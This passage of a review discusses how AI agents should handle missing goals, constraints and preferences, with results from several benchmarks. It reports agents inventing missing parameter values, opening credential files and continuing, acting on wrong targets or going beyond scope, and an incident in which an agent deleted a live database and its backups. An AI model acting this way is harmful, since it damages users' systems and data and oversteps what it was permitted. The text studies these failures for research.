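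One model writes both the question and the answer, knowing which values it removed, so every question asks about a missing value and every user supplies it. The conversations therefore contain no examples of a bad question failing for a model to learn from. The prompt also doesn't specify whether the removed values should belong to required arguments. Some loan calculators treat the down payment as optional, and for those the example would teach a model to ask an unnecessary question.

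The implicit calls may teach a model to guess missing parameters instead of asking for them. In another example from the paper, the user asks for a film ticket without giving a time, and the model looks up the showtimes and books the first one, though most people would want a say in the time. A model trained on both examples learns to ask about the length of a loan but to guess when someone is free to go to the cinema.

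On the Berkeley missing-parameter test, training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 7.0% to 30.5% and Qwen2.5 7B from 11.0% to 24.0%, but Granite 4.1 3B fell from 19.0% to 16.5% even though its overall score improved. In a smaller experiment with 2,000 examples, leaving out the error step lowered the missing-parameter score from 22.0% to 19.0% and the score on ordinary tasks from 41.0% to 35.0%. The errors therefore seem to have helped more with ordinary tasks than with the missing-parameter tasks they imitate. The scores move in half-point steps, which suggests 200 tasks per category, so a drop of three points is about six tasks. Leaving out the implicit calls barely changed the missing-parameter score, so they probably didn't hold it back.

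### Choosing which missing value to ask about

If several values are missing, subtraction gives the set but not the order in which to ask. Suri and colleagues' agent, SAGE-Agent, ranks questions by their value in much the same sense as M R and colleagues, with the chance of making the right call as the result to improve:

$$\text{EVPI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\Bigl[\max_{c}\, \pi(c \mid q, r)\Bigr] - \max_{c}\, \pi(c)$$

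Here *c* is a possible tool call, π(*c*) is the estimated probability that the user wants it, and *r* is the user's answer to question *q*. EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information. Suppose the Berlin office has four free rooms, each available in two layouts, and all eight possible calls are equally likely. A guess is right one time in eight. Once the user has chosen a room, two calls remain and a guess is right half the time, so asking about the room is worth 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8. Asking about the layout leaves four calls and is worth only 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8, so the agent should ask about the room first.

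SAGE-Agent subtracts a penalty for each question about an argument it has already asked about. It stops asking when the best remaining question is worth less than a tenth of the agent's current chance of being right. Its probabilities are crude because it treats every value on a finite list as equally likely and an open-ended argument as almost completely unknown. It therefore treats a missing subject line as seriously as a missing email address, although a wrong address does far more harm.

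The researchers tested the method on ClarifyBench, a benchmark they built with 92 tools for editing documents, controlling vehicles, trading stocks, booking travel and managing files. For the document tasks, they took successful tool calls, hid up to three arguments at random, and had GPT-4o write five requests that left those arguments out. A person then chose the best request. The other domains reuse requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. ClarifyBench also has clear requests and infeasible ones, whose tool calls would produce an error. The paper reports 716 tasks in total, but its counts for the three types add up to 652.

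With GPT-4o as the underlying model, SAGE-Agent got 59.7% of tool calls right on the ambiguous requests, which include those with missing values. The best alternative, an agent with the schemas in its prompt, got 55.7%. The abstract reports a relative improvement of "7–39%", and the lower end is this four-point difference. More impressively, SAGE-Agent asked 1.39 questions per task instead of 2.56.

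On clear requests, SAGE-Agent asked 1.08 questions per task when it should have asked none, possibly because its formula, as written, lowers the probability of a call for every empty argument, including optional ones. The agent also got 28% of the calls wrong on these requests, so many of its failures had little to do with missing information.

Suri and colleagues also used the probabilities in reinforcement learning on When2Call, a dataset in which a model must call a tool, ask a question, decline or answer directly. They scaled the reward for a tool call by the model's certainty, and the reward for a question by its uncertainty. In the best of three runs, the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters rose from 36.5% to 65.2%, compared with 55.0% under an ordinary reward. But accuracy barely changed (34.5% before training, 35.9% after) when the researchers instead measured it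 by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the four options.

### When the missing value is several steps away

The user may not know the value that the schema requires. Suppose a shipping tool needs the weight of a parcel of printed reports, and the agent knows the weight of one report but not how many the user wants to send. The missing parameter is the weight, but the agent should ask for the number of copies and calculate the weight itself.

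Li and colleagues built QuestBench around this kind of reasoning. Each problem is missing exactly one variable, and learning its value is enough to find the answer. In the logic puzzles, a program searches backwards from the conclusion for facts that would prove or disprove it. It then withholds a variable whose value decides between the two, and checks that the puzzle has become unsolvable. The model picks a question from a list, so a program can mark the choice. Problems with more missing values are at least as hard, because a problem with three still has one left after two good questions.

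The models, now old, included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose the right question in over 80% of the school maths problems but in under 50% of the logic and planning problems. Problem size probably explains part of this gap, since the maths problems have 3.5 variables on average, compared with 37.9 in logic and 46.0 in planning. But the models also failed to choose the right question in problems they could solve when no information was missing, so practice at solving tasks may not be enough to teach a model which question to ask.

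### How often models invent a value

Wang and colleagues argue that models tend to make up missing arguments because they are trained to predict the next word. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, repeats this as a finding. The benchmark's scores support this claim only indirectly, since they count how often a model asks the expected question. For requests that lacked key information, models did so in the following shares of cases.

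| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that tells it to ask when needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 78% |

A model that didn't ask for a missing value may have invented one, given up, or found it elsewhere. With the ordinary prompt, o3-mini never asked the expected question and still made the right calls in 16% of cases. The new prompt raised GPT-4o's rate of expected questions by 38 percentage points but its rate of correct calls by only 10, from 48% to 58%.

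Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, removed one value from the user's request and compared the values in the agent's tool calls with those from the original run. GPT-3.5-Turbo filled in values that departed from the task in about 58% of cases. The rate was about 21% when they only changed the order of the arguments in the tool's documentation, so the missing value probably accounts for a little under 40 percentage points. This is the closest of these measurements to a rate of invented values, but the model is very old.

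Crouse and colleagues report Berkeley scores for somewhat newer models, but these scores count failures of every kind. GPT-4o scored 61.0% on ordinary tasks and 35.5% when a parameter was missing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.5% and 31.5%. None of these studies shows how often a current model invents a value.

### Gaps without a slot

Checking a request against a tool's schema can reveal only missing information that has its own parameter. The email tool for the Berlin summary might require a recipient, a subject and a body. If the request leaves out the Berlin team, the recipient is missing and appears in *R* ∖ *P*. If the request leaves out the ban on customer names, every parameter can still be filled and *R* ∖ *P* doesn't change. "Do something with the revenue figures" doesn't determine which tool to use, so there is no *R* to subtract from. The check also misses the ambiguity between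 the two Annas, because "Anna" fills the recipient parameter. In long tasks, the missing input may be a fact that no tool takes as an argument.

A developer could add a required argument listing information to leave out, which would turn the ban on customer names into a missing parameter. That works only for prohibitions someone has anticipated, and the agent would have to ask about them before every email. Without that argument, a model trained only on schema-based episodes could learn that a request is complete once every required argument has a value, and send the customer names to Berlin.

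## Unstated goals, context and constraints in agent tasks

Two taxonomies cover gaps that a tool's schema cannot reveal. LHAW (Pu et al.) sorts missing information into goals, constraints, inputs and context. AM-Bench (Huang et al.) uses goals, context and constraints, and divides each into an ambiguous and a missing form. Of the three shared terms, only "goal" means roughly the same thing in both.

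### What each word covers

In LHAW, a goal gap leaves the deliverable or the standard for success unclear. "Write the summary" omits the subject, the reader and the length. A constraint gap leaves out how to do the work, such as a threshold, a date range, a rounding rule or a method. "List top customers" doesn't specify whether to rank customers by revenue or by something else. An input gap leaves it unclear where the material is, as in "Use the latest dataset". A context gap leaves out background knowledge that the user takes for granted, such as what an abbreviation means, how the company calculates overtime, or who "the team" is.

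In AM-Bench, the goal is the final result and anything else the agent must do for the task to count as finished. Context is the people, files, data sources and operating details that the agent needs, so it includes LHAW's inputs. Constraints define what the agent may and may not do, which data it may open, what needs approval and what must stay unchanged. These examples come from three of its tasks.

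| Gap | Full request | Ambiguous version | Missing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Count the lines in a file and submit the number | Pick "a suitable summary" of the file | Names the file but no deliverable |
| Context | Build a sales report from the one authoritative source | Use the "available task sources" | Says nothing about sources or how to submit the report |
| Constraint | Find meeting slots without opening protected profiles | Bans only clearly secret material, while the tools' descriptions link the profiles to the final submission | Contains no ban |

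The two sets of definitions would often classify parts of the Berlin email differently.

| Detail left out | LHAW | AM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| That the user wants a summary | Goal | Goal |
| The third quarter | Constraint | Context |
| The file with the revenue figures | Input | Context |
| The Berlin team | Context | Goal |
| The ban on customer names | Constraint | Constraint |
| A rule that a manager must approve the email | Constraint, though it fits none of the subtypes | Constraint |

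(The Berlin team counts as part of the goal in AM-Bench because the instructions for writing its missing-goal requests say to remove the recipient too.)

The distinction between the two meanings of "constraint" matters most for training. An agent that hasn't been told a threshold or a method will probably produce the wrong result, so it needs to ask for a value. If it hasn't been told about a prohibition, it can produce exactly the right result by forbidden means, so it needs to ask for permission. A model could easily learn to ask one kind of question and not the other, so a finding about "constraints" in one benchmark is weak evidence about the other.

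### How much of the loss asking recovers

Pu and colleagues tested models on weakened tasks from three existing benchmarks, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. MCP-Atlas covers a wide range of software tools, TheAgentCompany covers office work at a simulated company, and SWE-Bench Pro covers repairs to real code. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts passes, which is a generous standard because most users want the first attempt to work.

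On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5, which now has several successors, solved all 100 tasks when it had full information. After the researchers deleted one or two details from each task, it solved 47 without asking and 78 when it could ask. The gain of 31 tasks is easier to interpret as a share of the 53 that the deletions had cost. This share is the recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{ask}} - S_{\text{no ask}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{no ask}}}$$

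Here *S* is the success rate in each of three conditions, in which the agent can ask, can't ask, or has the full request. For the goal variants on MCP-Atlas, asking raised the success rate by 30.8 points from 42.3%, so recovery was 30.8 / (100 − 42.3), or 53%. The table gives Opus's results by dimension, with group sizes calculated from the published percentages.

| Benchmark | Dimension | Variants | Success without asking | Gain from asking (points) | Recovery |
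|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Goal | 52 | 42.3% | 30.8 | 53% |
| MCP-Atlas | Constraint | 49 | 36.7% | 40.8 | 65% |
| MCP-Atlas | Input | 49 | 40.8% | 42.9 | 72% |
| MCP-Atlas | Context | 12 | 91.7% | 0.0 | 0% |
| TheAgentCompany | Goal | 51 | 29.4% | 11.8 | 37% |
| TheAgentCompany | Constraint | 18 | 50.0% | 0.0 | 0% |
| TheAgentCompany | Input | 43 | 27.9% | 2.3 | 7% |

Leaving the context row aside, Opus and the other two models that had solved every full task, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, recovered least on MCP-Atlas when the goal was unclear. GPT-5.2 recovered 44% for goals, 67% for constraints and 62% for inputs, and Gemini 3 Pro recovered 50%, 59% and 80%. This may be because an agent with an unclear goal can usually find something to do, whereas an agent without a file name gets stuck and has an obvious question to ask. But the differences are small in absolute terms. Asking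 recovered 16 of Opus's 30 lost goal variants and 21 of its 29 lost input variants, so a handful of different outcomes would close that gap.

The groups also overlap because the researchers deleted two details from 62 of the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks. A task missing both a goal and an input counts in both rows, whichever deletion caused the failure. The score with full information is perfect partly because they kept only tasks that all three of these models had solved at least once. On new attempts, some tasks would fail by chance even with nothing missing, so the true loss is probably a little smaller than it looks, and the true recovery a little higher.

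The context row provides almost no evidence about whether asking for missing context helps. Opus solved 11 of the 12 variants without asking, so asking could recover only one failure, and it brought no net gain. The other four models solved between 75% and 92% of the same variants unaided, so most of the deleted details were evidently easy to guess or not needed. That may be an accident of which 12 variants ended up in the group, since some missing context does matter. A colleague who doesn't know how the firm calculates overtime will get the payroll wrong, and there is no reason to think an agent would do better.

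Gaps in other dimensions can also be guessable. In one goal example from TheAgentCompany, the full request is to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The weakened request omits that instruction but still specifies a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The listed question is what calculation to perform, and most people could work out the answer from the second column.

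On TheAgentCompany, the order is reversed. Opus recovered most on goals and nothing on constraints. The percentages are rough because they are calculated from its 61.5% success rate on the 13 original tasks, while the 85 variants draw on some of those tasks more than others. Opus also had less to gain, since it failed more than a third of the tasks even with full information, and an answer about the goal doesn't help an agent that can't operate the file server. The models don't agree on an order here either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also gained most on goals, but the two Gemini models gained most on constraints, where their 11.1 points amount to two variants out of 18.

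Results on SWE-Bench Pro suggest how much of the difference between dimensions is noise. Gemini 3 Flash never used the tool for asking, so having it should have made little difference. Yet when the tool was available, its success rate was 8.0 points lower on constraint variants and 16.7 points higher on context variants. Differences of that size between dimensions shouldn't influence what a developer trains on. A steadier result was that, without asking, all four models tested had their lowest success rate (57–64%) when a goal detail was missing.

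Recovery also depends on how well the agent asks. In 188 attempts where Opus asked something, a judge model found targeting errors in 39% and failures to use the answer in 7%. Among failed attempts, the rates were 68% and 12%, so poorly aimed questions seem to have caused more failures than ignored answers did.

The agents' instructions also mattered. The researchers warned agents in the prompt that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it, which real users rarely do. When the researchers added that the user was sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts at the MCP-Atlas tasks. When they instead described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124, and the gain from asking, measured by the share of intermediate checks passed, fell from 25.6 points to 16.7. The LHAW figures therefore better reflect what agents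 can recover when prompted to ask than what they recover by default.

### AM-Bench without the prompt to ask

AM-Bench has 48 tasks, such as transcribing audio, setting directory permissions and summarizing access logs. Each task comes in seven versions, a full request and the six weakened ones. Huang and colleagues tested five recent models in each of four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and carries out its tool calls). They ran every version three times with each of the 20 model-harness pairings, for a total of 20,160 runs.

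They score completion and compliance separately. A run is complete if the agent produced the required output by the required steps, compliant if the agent broke none of the rules in the full request, and successful if it is both. The recovery column below is calculated from the estimated gains with the same formula as before.

| Version | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked | Estimated gain (points) | Estimated recovery |
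|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 | 13% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 | 38% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 | 14% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 | 17% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 | 7% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 | 4% |

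No user replied to any of the agents' questions, so the gains are estimates. For each run in which the agent asked something, the researchers replaced the outcome with the average of three runs by the same model and harness on the full version of the task:

$$g = \mathbb{E}\bigl[C\,(F - J)\bigr]$$

*C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, *J* is 1 if the run succeeded, and *F* is the success rate of the three matching full runs. If an agent asks what to do with a file and then stops, and two of the three matching full runs succeeded, the run contributes two thirds instead of zero.

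This method is a sensible way to compare 20 systems without favoring those that suit a particular simulated user. But it assumes one question gets the agent everything it lacks. An agent that asks only where to save the output gets credit as though it had also learned what to produce. The method also ignores any rule the agent broke before asking. Both assumptions make the estimates too high for the questions agents actually asked.

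Because the agents' questions got no replies, an agent that correctly asked about a missing goal and then waited counts as having failed. About 30% of all missing-goal runs included a question and failed, so the 12.5% success rate understates how sensibly the agents behaved. But even among the runs without a question, only about 16% succeeded.

Much of the difference in estimated gains comes from how often agents asked questions. In the runs that included a question, replacing the outcome added about 76 points when the goal was missing and about 65 when a constraint was missing. But agents asked about goals more than six times as often, so the overall gains were 24.1 points for missing goals and 3.2 for missing constraints.

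Agents also asked more often when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, on average, for every model and every harness. This counts against the earlier argument that ambiguity is easier to notice than missing information. The difference was smaller for context and slightly reversed for constraints. Whether the agent can proceed at all may matter more than whether the information is ambiguous or missing. An agent that reads "pick a suitable summary" can pick one, while an agent that has only a file name has nothing to carry out.

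When the context was ambiguous, agents tended to search instead of asking. They used about 69% more tokens than with full information (181,100 per run against 106,900), presumably in part because they were comparing possible sources, but succeeded in only 27.8% of runs. In a real office, asking "Which of these is the official sales data?" would usually have taken less effort.

Request rates depend heavily on the harness as well as the model. Averaged over the six weakened versions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw. A developer who trains a model to ask in one harness should probably check that it still asks in another.

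### Rules the agent never saw

In AM-Bench, all 20 pairings of model and harness had a success rate of zero when constraints were missing. Agents finished the job in 77.5% of these runs, slightly more often than with full information, but broke a rule every time they finished. This uniformity is suspicious because the same systems differ widely in most other conditions.

The scheduling task shows how this can happen. In the full version, the request forbids the agent to open protected profiles or validation packets, and the tools' descriptions say that these expose private data and aren't needed. The missing version drops the prohibition and shortens the descriptions to neutral ones, such as "Open the readiness profile for this task." It also adds an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful." An agent that opens the profile is doing what the user suggested,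 and it fails because of a rule that it never saw. (The instructions for constructing the tasks allow this kind of suggestion but don't require it, so other tasks may be less misleading.)

The tasks therefore made failure nearly certain, so the zero result doesn't measure how recklessly agents behave. A careful human assistant might well have failed the scheduling task too. Agents complied in 98.7% of runs with the full request, which shows that they follow these rules when they can read them. For users, stating the rule is an easy and effective fix.

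The ambiguous version is a fairer test of whether agents ask for permission. In the scheduling task, the request still bans "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", which gives the agent a reason to check before opening anything doubtful, but it also tells the agent to decide whether it needs the readiness profile. Across all 48 tasks, agents asked a question in 5.8% of the ambiguous-constraint runs and broke a rule in 53.4%. The test is still slightly unfair, because telling an agent to decide hardly encourages it to ask.

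Huang and colleagues looked closely at 141 missing-constraint runs of GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness and found that the agent usually kept working after it opened sensitive material. It exposed secrets or internal data in 134 of the runs and went on to finish the task in 119. In a task to create a storage bucket, it read a packet of root credentials, which give full control of an account, in all three runs. Nobody had told the agent not to open these files, but their contents were a good reason to stop and tell the user. The agent asked a question in only 1.4% of its missing-constraint runs.

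The result suggests that agents mostly obey clear prohibitions. When a prohibition is absent or vague, they seldom ask whether they may use what they find, and they don't reliably stop when it contains sensitive information.

A training episode about a hidden rule should therefore contain some sign that a rule might exist. If the Berlin episode leaves the ban on customer names unstated but the spreadsheet marks that column as confidential, "Should I leave out the customer names?" is a reasonable question, and the model can learn that the marking is a reason to ask it. A version with neither the marking nor the rule would teach the model when not to ask.

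### Wrong targets and actions that go too far

In 2026, an agent at a company called PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups while reportedly working on a task in a staging environment, where developers test changes before release. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this and similar cases to motivate UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 tasks in running and maintaining software systems, such as deleting old code branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts.

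Each task has one correct action and 32 wordings of the request. The wordings vary in three ways while everything else stays the same:

- **Intent clarity** has four levels. The clearest states exactly what to do, and vaguer ones remove context and add signs that the system is live.
- **Target certainty** has four levels. The clearest names one object, and vaguer ones use phrases such as "the old one" that fit several.
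- **Blast radius** has two levels. The action affects either a contained system or a shared one where mistakes spread and are hard to undo.

Intent clarity corresponds roughly to the goal in AM-Bench. Target certainty concerns the same referential ambiguity as the example of the two Annas, but with branches and databases instead of people. Blast radius should affect how willing an agent is to guess, though it isn't itself a gap.

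A program compares the system's state before and after each run. It records a wrong target if the agent acted on anything other than the intended object. It records an out-of-scope action if the agent did more than the task required, for example by using a command that deletes too much. One run can count as both.

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness, none with one of today's strongest models. The agents acted on a wrong target in 13.1–31.8% of runs and went out of scope in 24.9–44.4%. They crossed at least one of these boundaries in 27.0–46.3% of all runs. The abstract gives a higher range, 55.8–67.8%, because it counts only runs in which the agent acted.

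The next table covers only runs in which an agent acted. It compares the clearest wording on each scale with the vaguest or, for blast radius, the contained system with the shared one.

| What varies | Correct and nothing more | Wrong target | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target certainty | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent clarity | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
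| Blast radius | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Unclear targets unsurprisingly caused by far the most damage, because an agent that guesses among several branches will usually pick a wrong one. But agents guessed worryingly often. With the vaguest targets, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness still acted in 36.4% of runs. DeepSeek V4 in the OpenCode harness acted in 81.3%, barely less than the 82.9% when the request named the target.

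The out-of-scope figures warrant more caution. Even when the request named its target, 31.4% of the agents' actions went further than the task required, and Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum necessary scope is debatable for a few tasks. As in AM-Bench, the request may not mention the limit that the agent exceeds, but most of these limits are easier to anticipate than a ban on opening a readiness profile. For example, someone who asks an agent to delete one temporary file would expect it to leave the others alone.

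The type of system mattered as well as the wording. Agents went out of scope in 14.4–37.6% of runs when the task was to change a single item such as an issue, a file or a software package. The rate was 59.8% for systems that control deployments and traffic, and 77.2% for systems that control infrastructure and monitoring, where one setting can affect many services.

Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but the pattern for intent was uneven. From the clearest intent to the vaguest, Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30.2%, 33.9%, 63.1% and 49.6% of runs. Ji and colleagues suggest that agents can offer candidates when the target is unclear, but have nothing specific to ask about when the intent is vague.

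This seems to conflict with AM-Bench, where agents asked most when the goal was missing, but the two benchmarks use different kinds of requests. AM-Bench's missing-goal requests may contain no instruction to carry out, while even a vague request in UnderSpecBench usually suggests some action. AM-Bench's ambiguous goals, which are closer to those vague requests, prompted far fewer questions than its missing goals. Both sets of results are consistent with the idea that agents ask when they are stuck or can see a list of options, and guess when they see one plausible action. Neither benchmark tested that idea directly, and they used different models and harnesses.

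Asking more often also didn't mean better judgment about when to act. Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7%. If Haiku had saved its questions for requests it would otherwise have got wrong, its remaining actions should have been more accurate than DeepSeek's, but about 42–44% of them were correct and within scope, compared with 44% of DeepSeek's. Haiku may be worse at these tasks, which would hide some of the benefit of asking. Because DeepSeek acted so much more often, it had both the highest share of fully correct runs (36.8%) and the highest share of wrong targets (31.8%). A developer who compared only success rates would therefore choose the agent that most often acted on the wrong target.

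Agents acted almost as often when the blast radius was large, in 64.0% of runs on shared systems and 65.5% on contained ones. The earlier definition of a question's value implies that asking is more worthwhile when a mistake would do more harm, so a well-calibrated agent would have acted much less often on the shared systems when the request was unclear.

Ji and colleagues propose training that rewards a model for asking when the target or scope is unclear and for acting when everything is specified, with a stricter standard for taking actions that are broad or hard to undo. They haven't tested this. To do so, a developer would need to record in each episode both the category of missing information and how much harm a wrong guess would do. For example, an unclear target is a minor problem when the agent is clearing a build cache but a serious one when it is deleting a database.

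## Unstated preferences

If the Berlin request leaves out "two-page", the agent can still write and send the summary. A nine-page version would break no rule, but the user would like it less. A missing recipient stops the task and a hidden ban can make the result unacceptable, while an unstated preference only affects how good the result is. The agent can finish the task without knowing the preference, so it has little reason to ask.

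Its questions are also less likely to reveal a preference. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) used tasks with 20–30 attributes on which users' preferences might differ, such as tone or the use of analogies. The average user cared about only two to four of them, so most questions drawn from the list would be about something that didn't matter to the user.

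Some users can't answer a clarifying question because they haven't formed a preference yet. *DimSteer* (2026), which presents a tool for adjusting the style of a draft, cites Slovic's argument that people often form preferences in response to the options they encounter. A user who has no answer to "What tone would you like?" may see at once that a particular draft is too stiff.

### When a question is worth asking

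Since a guess usually gives a tolerable result, the agent has to decide whether a better one is worth the user's time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a rule from decision theory, which is to ask if

$$\sum_{y} p(y)\,\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y] \;-\; \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)] \;>\; c$$

Here *a* is a choice, *U*(*a*) is its value to the user, *y* is a possible answer to the question, and *c* is the penalty for asking. The left side is the value of a question, defined earlier as the best expected result after the answer minus the best expected result now.

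Suppose a user asks for a hotel without saying whether it should be quiet or central. The agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the user wanting a quiet hotel and 0.4 to the user wanting a central one. A hotel that matches the user's preference is worth 1, and one that doesn't is worth 0.4.

| Agent's choice | If the user wants quiet (0.6) | If the user wants central (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
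| Book the quiet hotel | 1 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| Book the central hotel | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Ask, then book | 1 | 1 | 1, minus the cost of asking |

Without asking, the best choice is the quiet hotel, at 0.76. Asking first always gives a match, so it is better if the penalty for asking is less than 0.24.

With two options, asking is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*), where *p* is the probability of the more likely option and *m* is the value of a mismatch. This would fall from the original 0.24 to 0.06 if the agent were 90% sure that the user wanted quiet, or to 0.04 if the user would be nearly as happy in the wrong hotel (*m* = 0.9). If four in five users didn't care either way, it would fall to a fifth of 0.24, or about 0.05.

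The rule's weak point is that the developer has to pick *c*, because the rule gives no way to work out how much hotel quality ten seconds of a user's attention is worth. Dong and colleagues tried several values with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, on tasks that included predicting which of three flights a user would choose and shopping from a vague request. An agent that used the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

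*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticizes methods that pick whichever question is expected to reduce uncertainty most, because the answer may matter little to the user. If the hotel guest is equally likely to want a feather or a foam pillow, asking about pillows removes slightly more uncertainty (1 bit) than asking about quiet or central (0.97 bits), though most people would mind the wrong pillow much less. On household tasks with hidden preferences, the paper's agent satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked.

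Asking is less useful when the user can easily correct a wrong guess. If the agent proposes the quiet hotel, the user has to object only 40% of the time, so proposing takes less of the user's effort than asking unless a correction takes more than 2.5 times as much effort as an answer. Correcting a suggestion on a screen probably doesn't take that much effort, but correcting a non-refundable booking does.

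### UserBench

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu et al., 2025) tests whether agents can uncover a user's preferences while planning a trip. It includes 82 preferences about flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants, such as a direct flight or a king-sized bed, and 902 indirect ways of expressing them. Each scenario combines randomly chosen preferences, up to four for each of three parts of the trip. For each part, GPT-4o generated three suitable options, ten that violate a preference, and five that are irrelevant or absurd. The agent must search the options and recommend one. The cheapest suitable option scores 1, the other two score 0.8, and everything else scores 0.

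The simulated user, also GPT-4o, sorts each of the agent's messages into one of four types:

- If the agent asks a specific question about a preference the user holds, the user hints at it. Someone who wants a direct flight might mention a tightly packed schedule.
- If the agent asks a specific question about anything else, the user claims to have no particular preference.
- If the agent asks something vague, such as "Do you have any preferences for the car?", the user tells it to be more specific.
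- If the message isn't about preferences, the user chats and reveals nothing.

After three turns in a row without a successful question, the user volunteers a preference at random.

The researchers tested 11 models, all now old. Claude 4 Sonnet did best, uncovering 26.3% of the preferences by asking and being told another 7.9% without asking. GPT-4o uncovered 24.1% by asking, and Llama 3.1 8B uncovered 8.1%. Eight of the models recommended a suitable option less often than they would have by picking randomly from the non-absurd options (about 23%), partly because some of their searches failed. When agents could recommend several options and only the best one counted, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, while the share of preferences it uncovered by asking fell to 13.1%. It evidently gained by recommending more options, without learning more about the user.

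These percentages probably understate how much the models would learn from real people, because most customers would name a preference for the car if asked whether they had any.

The scores treat preferences as hard constraints, which is a more serious problem for training. If the user prefers direct flights, a flight with one layover scores 0, the same as an option that takes 1,000 hours and costs $1,000,000. In the hotel example, setting the value of a mismatch to 0 would raise the value of asking from 0.24 to 0.4. A model trained on such scores would learn to ask questions that aren't worth the user's time.

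### Training on hidden preferences

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses UserBench's travel scenarios as one of five training environments. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on conversations generated by GPT-4o, then applied reinforcement learning with a larger Qwen3 model as the simulated user. On the travel test, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.51, up from 0.14 before any training, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.57, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o. However, the training and test scenarios seem to draw on the same 82 preferences, so the models may partly have learned which questions the simulated traveler can answer. *EAU* (2026), another training method, uses UserRL's environments as one of its benchmarks.

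*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2025) trained Seed-OSS-36B on preferences about the conversation itself, such as wanting no questions or wanting them all at the start. Given a vague description of a problem, the model had to find the functions in a codebase that needed changing. One version earned rewards only for the task, while another also earned them for sparing the user effort and following the user's preference.

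| Training | Task score | Sessions with low user effort | Preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

The last column covers only runs in which the agent asked a question. Rewarding only the task made the model better at the task but worse at following preferences. This is unsurprising when a task can be completed without following them, and it suggests that preferences need their own reward. Adding one reduced task performance very little.

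In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to help users who don't yet know what they want. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 list what finished stories, articles and drawings contained, then make each list vaguer step by step. This produced a tree of preferences that might run from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat". The simulated user can state only the preferences it has discovered so far. Asking "What type of pet?" doesn't help it discover that it wants a cat, but suggesting a cat or including one in a draft does. The model earns a point for each discovery and loses up to one point for a long response.

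In creative writing, the trained Qwen3-8B uncovered 45.2% of the preferences that counted, compared with 39.0% for the same model when only prompted, and wrote about a third less text. Prompting alone made Llama 3.1 8B worse, because it mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. A model trained only on UserBench might well have the same problem, since one of that benchmark's examples of a good question is "What exact model of the car do you like?"

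The evidence from real users is weaker. Kim and colleagues had 75 people each write something with one of three models, and 84% of those with the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% of those with the untrained one. If the groups were equal in size, that is a difference of one person, 21 against 20. The trained model's ratings were also higher early in the conversation, when its suggestions should help most.

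### Preferences that no question would reach

A generator can give a simulated user any preference, such as wanting a hotel with a piano in the lobby. No sensible agent would ask about pianos, so training on many episodes like this would teach an agent to ask about everything, just as arbitrary house rules would.

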